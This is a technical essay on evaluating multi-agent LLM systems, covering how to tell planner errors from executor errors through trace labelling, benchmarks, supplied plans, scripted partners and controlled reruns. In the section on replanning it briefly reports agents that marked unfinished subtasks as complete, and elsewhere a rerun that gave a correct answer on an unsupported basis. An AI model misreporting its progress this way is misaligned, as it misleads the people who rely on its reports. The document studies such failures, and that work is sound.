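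Some of the certain cases were also very easy to label. According to Ma and colleagues' notes, five of the 15 labels mark a step at which the model service returned a content-filter error, which is easy to find in a log. Such an error is hardly a mistake by the agent whose turn it was, but the guidelines required the experts to name an agent. An expert can therefore be certain where a run broke down, while the label gives little evidence of whether the planner or the executor performed badly.

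Chen and colleagues measured agreement more formally, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Before any discussion, their three annotators reached 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step. Krippendorff's usual advice is to require at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones, so the step labels fall just below the lower threshold. The annotators had complete traces and experience debugging such systems. It is unclear how many traces were labelled by more than one annotator, because the protocol began by dividing the traces among them.

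### Who is to blame for a loop

Runs that get stuck in a loop are especially hard to label because both agents act in every round and each round looks like a new mistake. CHIEF groups the repeated steps and, as a rule of thumb, blames the planner if it repeats its instruction despite errors, and the executor if it keeps failing while the planner makes valid changes to the plan.

This rule works well on one of the example traces in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*. At step 4 the planner asks for information about version 2 of a resource. The browsing agent reports that version 1 is out of date and supplies a link to version 2. At step 6 the planner tells the browsing agent to keep searching around version 1, and it repeats this instruction in different words for several rounds, until the browsing agent gives an answer based on the wrong version. The planner is clearly to blame, because it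 had the link it needed and did not use it.

The run with the missing calendar control shows how the rule can mislead. The planner switched from scrolling to the calendar, back to scrolling, and then to a pattern in the web addresses, while the browsing agent kept failing. A reader who goes by the surface of the trace will blame the browsing agent, but Ma and colleagues blamed both agents for the calendar problem.

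The rule requires the planner's changes to be "valid", which would exclude the impossible calendar instruction. But whether that instruction was valid depended on how the website worked, and a judge that has only the log may be unable to tell.

The paper's example of an executor error shows another weakness in the rule. The planner asks for a place in a certain area with 24-hour, self-service printing. The browsing agent ignores "self-service" and returns an unsuitable place. The planner points out the omission and restates the requirements, but the browsing agent makes the same mistake. CHIEF attributes the failure to the browsing agent, which seems fair. But the planner more or less repeated its command after an error, so the first half of the rule would make the planner responsible.

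This case differs from the one about versions in whether the instruction was still a good one given what the planner knew by then. It is better to judge that directly for each round, and then judge separately whether the executor followed the instruction and reported the result accurately. If the instruction was bad and the executor also failed to follow it or misreported the result, both agents share the blame.

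Looking for loops helps a judge match the human labels. When Liao and colleagues removed the loop search from their method, agent accuracy fell from 74.1% to 55.2% on the Magentic-One failures and from 66.7% to 44.4% on the generated teams. Their method also distinguishes a bad instruction from a failure to follow a good one, but the test removed the whole search, so it does not show how much that distinction contributes.

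### What failure categories can show

Another way to read traces is to sort what went wrong into types. The best-known scheme is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). It has 14 types of failure in three groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Failing to ask for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input |
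| Checking the result | Stopping too early, checking incompletely, checking incorrectly |

Such categories are useful for describing how a system fails. If a third of failed runs end without anyone checking the answer, a team knows which safeguard to try first and can see whether that failure becomes rarer after a change. Labellers can also assign several categories to one run, so they don't have to choose a single cause.

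The categories do not correspond to planner and executor, however. Both of CHIEF's example loops would count as repeated steps, although the planner caused one and the browsing agent the other. Failing to ask for clarification looks like the executor's fault, but a vague instruction may have made clarification necessary. Ma and colleagues place the calendar incident under misalignment between agents, which describes it accurately but does not show which agent was at fault.

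A category's frequency in failed runs doesn't show that it causes failure. If agents repeat steps in 40% of failed runs and 38% of successful ones, repetition is mostly harmless. If the figure for successful runs were 5%, repetition would be a plausible cause, though hard tasks might be causing both the repetition and the failures. To find out, an evaluator has to prevent repetition in some runs and check whether those runs succeed more often.

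### A labelling protocol that allows for doubt

The weaknesses of existing labels suggest using a protocol that lets readers leave the cause of a failure undecided. It takes about twice as much labour as having one person read each trace, so a team with many failures should apply it to a random sample of them.

1. **Assemble the complete record.** Include each agent's prompts, inputs and tools as well as its outputs. Number the steps, and mark every change of plan as the start of a new attempt. Add some successful runs, so that the labels also cover mistakes that the system survived.
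2. **Fix the rules before reading.** Write down which definition of the decisive error applies and which agent had the job of checking. Judge the planner by what it knew when it gave the instruction.
3. **Have two people label every trace separately.** Neither should see the other's labels or a model's verdict. A model can still help afterwards, by pointing to steps that both people overlooked.
4. **Ask about each side separately.** For every attempt, the labellers record whether the planner made a mistake that mattered and whether an executor did. The answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot tell", with the step number and the evidence.
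5. **Give one verdict for the run.** The options are planner, executor, both, neither and cannot tell. "Neither" covers service errors and impossible tasks. "Cannot tell" requires a note of the missing evidence.
6. **Calculate agreement before any discussion.** Afterwards a third person settles the differences, and may settle on "both" or "cannot tell". Keep the original labels.
7. **Report the planner's and the executor's shares as ranges.** Where the system allows it, rerun a sample of the failures to test the labels.

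The invented figures below show the last two steps for 100 failures.

| Verdict | Labeller A | Labeller B | Runs on which A and B agree | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 25 | 20 | 16 | 22 |
| Executor | 40 | 45 | 34 | 41 |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 8 | 17 |
| Neither | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Cannot tell | 12 | 10 | 5 | 11 |

The labellers agree on 70 of the 100 runs, but they would agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two labellers, corrects for this. Multiplying the two labellers' shares for each verdict and adding up the products gives the expected chance agreement, here 0.2725. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

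κ = (0.70 − 0.2725) / (1 − 0.2725) = 0.59.

That is moderate agreement. At least one labeller chose "both" in 22 runs, but they agreed on it in only eight. They evidently have different ideas of joint blame, so the guidelines need examples of it.

In the final labels, the planner was at fault in 39 to 50 runs and the executor in 58 to 69. The upper figures assume that the component was at fault in every unclear run. Runs in which both were at fault count towards both ranges, so the planner and executor figures should not be expected to add up to 100. If the guidelines had required a single culprit for every run, the 37 runs labelled "both", "neither" or "cannot tell" could have been assigned to either component, and the planner's share could have been anywhere from 22% to 59% on the same traces.

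## Testing the plan and the execution each on its own

An evaluator can avoid some of the guesswork of labelling traces by testing the planner and the executor separately. The evaluator scores the planner's plans without executing them, and tests the executor on plans of known quality.

The second test also makes it possible to split the pair's success rate, *s* = *p* × *e* + (1 − *p*) × *r*. Supplying sound plans measures *e*, the executor's success rate with them, and supplying deliberately flawed ones measures *r*, the rate at which it rescues them. The planner's share of sound plans then follows:

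*p* = (*s* − *r*) / (*e* − *r*).

In the pair that succeeds 54% of the time, suppose the executor succeeds with 72% of the sound plans it receives and none of the flawed ones. Then *p*, the share of the planner's plans that are sound, is 0.75. If the executor also succeeds with 20% of the flawed plans, *p* is 0.65. The calculation assumes that the supplied plans resemble the planner's own. If the evaluator's sound plans are shorter, for example, the executor's measured success rate with sound plans, *e*, is too high, and the calculation attributes some of the executor's failures to the planner.

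### Scoring a plan without running it

OrchBench, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, replaces the executors with a simulator. The planner receives a task already divided into subtasks, usually 10 to 100. A graph shows which subtasks need the results of which others. Each subtask takes a fixed amount of time and a fixed number of tokens, and has a grade for how much its result worsens when an agent shortens it. The planner also receives the number of agents it may use and the amount of text each can hold in memory.

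It then has to assign every subtask to an agent and order a transfer wherever one agent needs another's result. For each transfer, it also has to choose how much of the result to keep. Keeping everything uses more tokens and fills the recipient's memory, but keeping too little loses information.

The simulator works through the subtasks in order. A subtask starts once its agent is free and the subtasks it depends on have finished. If the plan omits a transfer, the simulator halves the quality of that input, and if an agent's memory overflows, it compresses the contents and lowers their quality. The quality of each result is the geometric mean of the quality of its inputs, reduced further by any compression. The same plan always gets the same score:

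Score = (*Q* + min(1, *C*/*M*) + min(1, *T*₁/*T*)) / 3.

*Q* is the average quality of the final results. *C* is the time taken by the longest chain of dependent subtasks, and no plan can finish faster than this. *M* is the time this plan takes. *T* is the number of tokens the plan uses, and *T*₁ is the number a single agent would use.

Suppose the task is to calculate a company's revenue growth. Reading each of two annual reports takes four minutes, and the calculation takes two minutes. One agent working alone uses 10,000 tokens. Passing a figure to another agent uses 1,000 more but takes no time.

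| Plan | Quality | Time | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, figure passed on | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Two agents, transfer forgotten | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| One agent does everything | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The plan with the missing transfer gets a higher combined score than the slow plan that works, even though one year's revenue isn't enough to calculate growth. An evaluator looking for planner errors should therefore check the quality figure and the number of missing transfers before the combined score.

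To validate the simulator, Ren and colleagues had six models carry out real tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and compared the quality of the results with the simulated scores. The correlation was 0.816, and the simulation used 1.3% as many tokens as the real runs. But six models are very few for a correlation, and this one falls to 0.421 without Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini and rises to 0.949 without GLM-5.1. The simulated time and token figures, which make up two thirds of the score, did not track the real ones, which Ren and colleagues attribute to differences between agent frameworks. Because the real runs tested complete systems, part of the correlation may also come from strong models being good at both planning and execution.

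A smaller experiment is more convincing because only the plan changed and the executing model stayed the same. For 20 tasks, the researchers used the simulator to choose one transfer to add, and the average score rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5. Adding transfers at random would show how much of that gain came from the simulator's choice and how much from sharing more information of any kind.

Most of the difference between planners on OrchBench comes from omitted transfers of results. On tasks with 100 subtasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted 0.07 transfers on average and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini omitted 22.7. When Ren and colleagues rescored the same plans without the penalty for omissions, the quality gap between the two models shrank from 0.247 to 0.011. These two planners would be almost equally good in a pipeline that passes results on automatically. Stronger planners have the same problem on larger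 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 included 98% of the necessary transfers with 500 subtasks but only 44% with 1,000.

In OrchBench, the planner receives ready-made subtasks and writes no instructions, so the benchmark covers only part of what a planner passes to the executor. A planner that would ask for the wrong year's report or write an instruction as vague as "research the semiconductor shortage" could still get a perfect score.

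*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model decide how to divide the task. In one setting, the model receives a request and a list of tools and writes the complete plan, including every tool call. In another, it sees a partly finished run and chooses the next one to three actions. A language model judges whether the plan is logical, executable and complete, using a validated solution for reference. GPT-5 wrote a correct complete plan in 74.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 19.5%. The figures for choosing the next few actions were much closer, at 77.4% and 57.6%. Testing only complete plans may therefore underrate a planner that works step by step.

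The benchmark also includes impossible tasks, which are relevant to failures like the missing calendar control. When the researchers removed a tool that a task needed, GPT-5 identified the task as impossible 75% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16% of the time. Adding irrelevant tools lowered GPT-5's share of correct complete plans from 77% to 55%. Tests should therefore give planners the same tool list they have in use.

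Sun and colleagues suggest that a high plan score with poor execution results points to a problem with the executor. That is a reasonable first guess, but the judge may also have approved a plan that this executor could not follow. For example, a judge without information about the website could approve the step "Set the calendar to 2015" even if the executor has no way to carry it out there.

### Giving the executor its plan

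The cleanest way to test execution is to give the model nothing to plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that listed a number for each word. On each turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones almost never made a mistake on a single turn. Models were also more likely to make mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in their context.

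The length of the supplied plan therefore matters. If an executor gets each step right with a constant probability of 99%, it completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so 90% of the time. A test with five-step plans would hardly distinguish these two executors, and an evaluator who then saw the weaker one fail on long tasks might wrongly suspect the planner.

Real tasks leave the executor more freedom, so it may not follow the plan at all. Liu and colleagues measured this for their coding agent, using the four phases of its standard plan (locate, reproduce, patch and validate). Write Φ for the set of phases in the plan and *A* for the set of phases that appear in the run. The measure has three parts:

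- Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear at all, |Φ ∩ *A*| / |Φ|.
- Order is the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances are in the planned order, divided by |Φ|.
- Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases of its own. It is |Φ| / |Φ ∪ *A*|.

Overall compliance is the cube root of the product of coverage, order and fidelity. In one of the paper's examples, the agent wrote a test at step 1, looked for the bug only at step 5, patched the code at step 8 and validated the patch at step 10. All four phases appear, so coverage is 1. Three are in the right order, so order is 0.75. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, fidelity is 1 and compliance is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.91, even though the patch did not fix the bug.

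The measure records which phases appear, regardless of how well the agent carried them out. It also penalises useful additions, so a run that follows the plan perfectly but also runs the project's existing tests scores 0.8 for fidelity and 0.93 for compliance. This matters when comparing models, because GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran those tests unprompted.

Under the standard plan, compliance hardly distinguished successful runs from failed ones:

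| Model | Issues resolved | Compliance when successful | Compliance when unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |

DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely than GPT-5 mini but resolved far fewer issues. On the hardest issues, GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely when it succeeded than when it failed (compliance of 0.83 against 0.68), but it probably solved few of these, so the difference is uncertain.

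Changing the plan shows more about its value. Each model attempted the same 500 software issues under the standard plan and under seven alternatives:

| Change to the standard plan | Effect on issues resolved |
|---|---|
| No plan at all | Small drop for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, larger for both DeepSeek models |
| No reproduction phase | Drop for all four, most severe for DeepSeek-R1 |
| No validation phase | Large drop for GPT-5 mini, slight for DeepSeek-V3 |
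| Existing tests added at the start and end | Minimal drop for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, larger for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change, except a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 up from 191 to 196, moderate drops for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Plan repeated every five steps | Gains for all four |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan can do more harm than no plan. This may be because models tend to skip steps that the plan leaves out. With no plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced the bug without being told to. When the plan left out only that phase, they reproduced the bug less often and resolved fewer issues.

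DeepSeek-R1 is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Under the plan without reproduction, it wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs, which led to repeated errors and ended the runs early. The harmless request for a summary produced the same fault in 413 runs. Its collapse therefore seems to come more from sensitivity to prompt changes than from the quality of the plan. Evaluators who supply plans should include a similarly trivial change as a control.

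### Plans that agents write and then abandon

In these tests someone else wrote the plan, whereas in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* each model wrote its own, which then went to a general-purpose executor running on the same model. A rule-based checker compared the plan's steps with the agent's actions. It counted the plan as followed only if every checkable step appeared in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between.

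The study's headline range has models keeping their plans in 22–45% of runs across three benchmarks, but it leaves out the lowest result, 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software repair. On the fourth benchmark, a set of web tasks called WebArena, the models kept their plans in 42–68% of runs.

Agents followed long plans least often. On another set of web tasks, Qwen3.6-35B followed 62% of its shortest plans and 4% of those with more than ten steps. Some decline is inevitable because a plan counts as followed only if the agent follows every step. An agent that follows each step with probability 0.9 will follow a four-step plan 66% of the time and a twelve-step plan 28% of the time. The observed decline is steeper, so agents are probably also more likely to deviate at any given step when the plan is long.

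The researchers then built executors that enforce the kind of plan the model has declared. Success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and from 36% to 44% on software repair. Enforcing the plan may explain only part of the gain, because the method that did best on ALFWorld also gets more attempts. It carries out several candidate plans, and a judge chooses the best run.

This set-up can separate choosing a kind of plan from carrying it out. The researchers ran every task with each of four kinds: a plan fixed in advance, one revised after each step, one divided among workers, and several candidates tried separately. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, the best single kind solves 70, at least one of the four solves 85, and the model's own choices solve 62. Always using the best single kind would then solve eight more tasks than the model's choices, and choosing perfectly for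 each task would solve 23 more. In the study, the models' own choices did worse than the best single kind on every benchmark.

Luck can easily inflate the figure for perfect choices. If each kind has a 50% chance on a task, at least one of the four will succeed 94% of the time, even though all four are equally likely to succeed. Running each kind several times and averaging the results reduces this inflation.

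### When leaving the plan is the right decision

A low compliance score can mean that the executor lost track of a good plan or that it noticed the plan was bad. Liu and colleagues found 96 cases in which a model resolved an issue without a plan but not with the standard one, though only 31 remained after they allowed for random variation between runs. In the cases they examined by hand, the standard plan required a test that reproduced the bug. The model wrote an incorrect test, then kept changing its patch to satisfy it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote the correct patch. These cases show that following a plan can lead a model to persist in an error. They don't prove that skipping the test is good practice, because the model may have remembered some of the correct patches from its training data.

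An evaluator can tell good judgment from carelessness by giving executors both sound and flawed plans. Suppose two executors each receive equal numbers of both. The first follows 95% of each kind. The second follows 90% of the sound plans but only 30% of the flawed ones, and in the remaining cases it reports the problem or finds another way. Their average compliance is 95% and 60%, yet most teams would prefer the second executor. Evaluators should therefore report the two rates separately, along with how often each executor completes the task.

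A judge that reads the trace can partly allow for this. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes one that gives full marks if a change of plan was necessary and the agent then followed the revised plan exactly. The judge still has to decide whether the change was necessary, which often amounts to deciding whether the planner or the executor erred. An executor that isn't permitted to revise the plan may be right to stop and report a flawed instruction, and a compliance score should not count that as a failure.

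### Testing with a fixed partner

Testing an agent with supplied plans cannot show how it responds when its partner makes a mistake. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) test this in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* by giving every model they evaluate the same partners. Their benchmark has 240 tasks, each with one scripted teammate that causes a particular problem, such as withholding a fact or pressing for an unsafe shortcut. The other teammates run on the same three small models throughout.

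The scripted teammate sends only prepared replies. Language models classify what the tested model has just written, for example as a challenge or as agreement, and the script chooses a reply accordingly. The test can therefore respond to what each model writes while keeping the facts and the pressure the same for every model. Code checks the final result.

Each model first attempts every task alone with all the facts. Only the tasks it solves count towards its score, so if it later fails with a teammate, the reason is unlikely to be that it can't do the underlying work. It then does those tasks with a well-behaved teammate and again with a difficult one. Across 19 models, scores fell by 20.2 to 46.6 points when the teammate was difficult. Because the models solved different tasks alone, their scores are based on different sets of tasks, but the ranking hardly changed when Wu and colleagues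 estimated scores on a common set.

The kind of problem the scripted partner causes affects the ranking much more, and can reverse it. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 92% of the tests in which it had to get a missing fact from a teammate, but only 64% of those in which it took over flawed work from a weaker model. Grok 4.7 passed 24% of the first kind and 86% of the second.

These tests don't use the model as a planner or an executor, but the same method would work for both roles. To test planners, an evaluator could script a browsing agent that clicks the wrong control and reports success, then count how often each planner detects the error. To test executors, the evaluator could script a planner that gives an instruction the website makes impossible, then check whether the executor reports the problem. In both cases, the model should first do the task with a partner that acts correctly and reports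 accurately, so that the evaluator can discard tasks the model fails even then.

### What separate tests miss

Testing with a fixed plan leaves out replanning, which is much of a planner's work. Zambrano and colleagues compared fixed plans with plans that the agent rewrote at every step, on 158 web tasks that models without a plan had never solved. With ordinary lists of steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved about 15 tasks at least once in five attempts when it replanned, and nine with a fixed plan. But it solved them less reliably when replanning, so its success rate over all attempts was only slightly higher, 3.7% against 3.0%. GPT 4.1-mini did equally well both ways. The replanning agents also used one model for both planning and execution, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of replanning.

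Replanning can help or hurt, and scores for first plans cannot show which. In some traces, the agents that rewrote their plans looped or marked unfinished subtasks as complete. OrchBench cannot detect such behaviour because its simulator returns nothing to the planner during the task. Sun and colleagues' tests of the next few actions come closer to detecting it, but the planner responds to a recorded history and never receives the results of its choice.

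Recovery also depends on both components. An executor may report a failed download clearly, and the planner may then find another source. When the two are tested separately, the executor gets a failure for the download and the planner has no chance to respond. Scripted partners restore part of this exchange, but only for the mistakes that the evaluator thought to include. Measuring how well a particular planner and executor suit each other requires running them together.

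An evaluator can at least check whether what the separate tests leave out matters by comparing their results with the complete system's success rate. Suppose 80% of the planner's first plans are sound, and the executor completes 75% of sound plans and 10% of unsound ones. The expected success rate is 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 62%. If the complete system reaches only 50% on the same tasks, and the difference is too large to be chance, either the agents perform worse together than they do separately, or the plans used to test the executor were easier than the planner's own. A rate of 70% would suggest that replanning repairs some failures. A rate of 62% would not rule out either effect, because losses from misleading reports and gains from replanning can cancel out.

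## Rerunning a failed task with only the plan or only the executor changed

A replay restarts a recorded run from a saved point, with or without a change. If an evaluator corrects only the planner's instruction and the replays usually succeed, that is direct evidence that the instruction mattered. Someone who only reads the trace has to guess whether it did. The planner and executor also keep working together during a replay, so the result includes the replanning and recovery that tests of each one alone leave out.

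### The procedure

1. **Save the state.** At every step, store each agent's context and everything the tools can change, such as files, databases and the browser's history. A log of messages isn't enough. Ma and colleagues could not restart the failures in Who&When from the published logs, so they ran the tasks again and recorded failures of their own.
2. **Form a hypothesis.** Write down the suspect step, the agent and the correction, for example that the planner should have asked for the spreadsheet at step 1.
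3. **Change one thing.** Restore the state just before the suspect step. To test the plan, correct the instruction and keep the executor. To test the executor, keep the instruction and use a better executor. A corrected instruction should use only what the planner could have known at that point, and it must not give away the answer.
4. **Continue the run.** Let the agents act freely from there, so that the later steps can respond to the change.
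5. **Repeat.** Language models can act differently each time, even from the same state, so one rerun shows very little.
6. **Compare with unchanged reruns.** Restart the original plan and the original executor from the same point, equally often.

Replacing the executor can also change the planner's later instructions, because the planner reads different reports. The measured effect includes the effect of those changes. An evaluator could reuse the instructions from the original run, but they would often refer to situations that didn't arise in the rerun.

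### Why some reruns must stay unchanged

A task chosen because it failed may succeed by chance when it is rerun. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems working on web tasks. They restarted each task from the beginning up to three times without changing anything, and 6.9% of the failures turned into successes. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed.

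They also gave the systems feedback on the failed answer before each new attempt. With self-criticism, 4.3% of the failures became successes, and with a separate critic, 3.7% did. Without the unchanged reruns for comparison, either figure could have been mistaken for a modest benefit.

A rerun can even succeed while the original fault remains. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the pages the agents retrieved did not contain the observations. An unchanged rerun gave the correct answer, 30%, but its output cited general historical patterns as the basis.

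The invented figures below show how to use the control. An evaluator restarts one failed run 20 times under each of three conditions, always from the same point.

| Condition | Successes | Difference from unchanged | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 3 of 20 (15%) | – | – |
| Corrected plan, original executor | 12 of 20 (60%) | +45 points | 18 to 72 |
| Original plan, better executor | 5 of 20 (25%) | +10 points | −15 to 35 |

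If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the success rates with and without the change, and *n* is the number of reruns in each condition, the interval is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*].

The evaluator can conclude that the corrected plan makes this run more likely to succeed, although the size of the gain is very uncertain. The better executor may not have helped, since three of its 20 reruns would probably have succeeded without it. But the interval includes gains of up to 35 percentage points, so the test doesn't rule out the original executor as a cause of the failure. The evaluator would need about 250 reruns of each condition to reliably detect a true gain of 10 percentage points.

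The corrected plan also beat the better executor in a direct comparison, by 35 points (interval 6 to 64), so it was the more effective of these two repairs. This does not show that the planner was at fault, because a new plan can succeed by working around an executor's weakness, as the request for a spreadsheet does.

All 60 reruns are of a single failure. To estimate how often better plans would help, an evaluator has to repeat the test on a random sample of failures. Rerunning many failures a few times each is more useful for this than rerunning one failure many times.

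A rerun can also fail even though the correction worked, because the agents make a new mistake later. *CUADebug* (2026), which tests diagnoses of agents that operate a computer, therefore counts reruns separately if the original error is gone but a new critical error appears. An evaluator who looks only at final success would reject those diagnoses as wrong.

### DoVer: editing the planner's messages

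Ma and colleagues automated most of this procedure in a system called DoVer, short for "do, then verify". It has four stages:

1. **Split the run.** A language model finds the points where the planner made a new plan and divides the trace there. Each part, called a trial, contains one plan and its execution.
2. **Propose a cause.** For each trial, the model names a suspect agent and step and gives a reason.
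3. **Write an edit.** The model turns this hypothesis into a new instruction to an executor or a revised plan.
4. **Restart the run.** The system restores everything before the suspect step, inserts the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

Another model then compares the new runs with the old one. It checks whether the agents carried out the edit and how many milestones they reached, out of up to five taken from a human solution. These checks lead to one of four verdicts:

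| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
| Validated | At least two of the three runs succeed |
| Partially validated | Fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents carry out the edit and get about one milestone further |
| Refuted | Fewer than two succeed, and in at least two the agents carry out the edit without getting that much further |
| Inconclusive | Anything else, often because the agents did not carry out the edit |

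Ma and colleagues tested DoVer on Magentic-One with three sets of questions and on a second system with GSMPlus, a set of maths problems.

| Failed tasks | Edited trials | Successful reruns | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
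| GAIA, other easy questions | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

The DoVer paper's methods and results include no unchanged reruns, so it is unclear how many of these successes the edits caused. The paper compares DoVer with two methods that criticise the final answer and then revise it or let the agents continue for one more round. Neither repaired any of the 26 failures in the second row. But both start from the end of the run, so they don't show how often the agents would succeed if restarted from the suspect step without an edit.

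The missing control matters most for the maths problems. The system had solved 91% of them on the first attempt, so a simple rerun would probably have fixed some of the 214 failures by chance. On the web tasks, chance is less likely to explain everything. Luan and colleagues also tried targeted edits on Magentic-One, with other tasks and another model, and repaired 18.8% of the failures, compared with 3.9% for restarts at random steps without a diagnosis.

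The rule for "validated" can also mislead in single cases. If unchanged reruns succeed with probability *q*, an edit that has no effect still gets at least two successes in three reruns with probability 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³, which is 6% when *q* is 0.15 and 22% when *q* is 0.30. An edit that raises the success rate from 15% to 40% would still miss the threshold 65% of the time.

A failed rerun sometimes clearly refutes the hypothesis. In one run, the hypothesis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. DoVer told the agent to open the file, the agent did so, and the run failed again. In other cases, the hypothesis may be right, but the rerun fails because the edit was poor or because of a second mistake later in the run. The quality of the edits seems to matter, since the share of successful reruns fell from 17.6% to 11.3% when a small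 model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the edits instead of GPT-4o.

DoVer edits only the planner's messages, so it can show that a different instruction would have helped but cannot test whether a better executor would have. Failures caused by an executor's missing abilities therefore tend to count as inconclusive, and inconclusive results made up 29% to 67% of trials.

The three runs had been inconclusive for this reason, and Ma and colleagues solved them only after improving the browsing agent's scrolling and PDF handling. They don't report whether the improved tools would have been enough without the edits, so these cases show that the executor contributed to the failures but not whether the plan also needed correcting.

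### When any success counts as proof

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a more lenient rule. It takes a failed run by a single agent and tries up to three replacements for each step. A step counts as a cause if any of them leads to success. This method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but the paper reports no reruns without a replacement.

Without that control, the rule makes it too easy to mistake a chance success for evidence of a cause. If each rerun has a 15% chance of succeeding regardless of the replacement, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 39%. Over five steps, with 15 reruns in all, the chance of wrongly labeling at least one step a cause is 91%.

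The results on programming tasks suggest that many failures could be repaired without diagnosing them first. Asking the model to criticise and rewrite its answer repaired 80% of failures, compared with 41% for CausalFlow, although the rewrites changed much more of the code.

On the two web-search benchmarks, Bonagiri and colleagues had a language model predict whether the run would have succeeded after a replacement, instead of continuing the run. The model that wrote the replacements had the correct answer in its prompt, with an instruction not to use it directly. When the researchers removed the answer, performance fell by 21 points on one benchmark and 6 on the other. The 42.7% therefore includes both repairs the researchers tested and repairs a model only predicted would work, and some of these repairs may have depended on the answer.

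### Scoring a diagnosis against its own control

The benchmark that Canale and Soulis (2026) describe in *ReplayRCA* has the control built in. A model reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The evaluator restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue, five times in all. The evaluator also replays the agent's own action at the same step five times. The score is

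success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action.

The tasks come from the simulated back office of an online shop, where an agent issues refunds, corrects stock and writes to customers. Canale and Soulis used 62 failures and tested 13 models as diagnosers. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, with an interval of 40 to 63. None of the differences between the models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the results don't establish a ranking.

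One failure shows why the control must start at the same step as the repair. The agent handled a complaint about late deliveries, but the email to the customer was missing or incomplete.

| Diagnosis | Successes after the repair | Successes unchanged, same step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order at step 34 (Claude Haiku 5.5) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Change a refund at step 42 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
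| Send a different email at step 43 (Grok 4.7) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |

Three successes in five were worth 60 points at step 34. At step 42, the agent achieved the same without any help.

The same thing happened across the whole benchmark. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that rarely recovered when restarted just before the agent's first irreversible action. Restarts from that point succeeded 3.5% of the time on average, but unchanged replays from random steps succeeded 27.7% of the time. An evaluator who measured the control only at the early point would have overrated repairs made at later steps.

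A repair can work without addressing the original mistake. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the company's policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy and correcting the refund are both valid repairs. In a pipeline where the planner omits the policy from its instructions and the executor issues the refund, the first repair would point to the planner and the second to the executor. An evaluator could therefore ask for the best planner repair and the best executor repair and score both, rather than let the diagnoser choose between them.

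Nobody has yet shown that the scoring works as well for planners and executors, since these runs had a single agent. The evidence also comes from one simulated company, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of the 62 failures. Failures that need two corrections can't score well, because the diagnoser is allowed to change only one action. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

### Redrawing a decision instead of correcting it

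Repair tests depend on someone writing a good repair. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) avoids this by drawing new decisions from the same model. For each step in a failed run, it keeps all the earlier steps, draws a new decision from the same context and continues the run many times. It then measures how often the outcome is still bad. If a new decision at some step often leads to a good outcome, the outcome was still open at that point.

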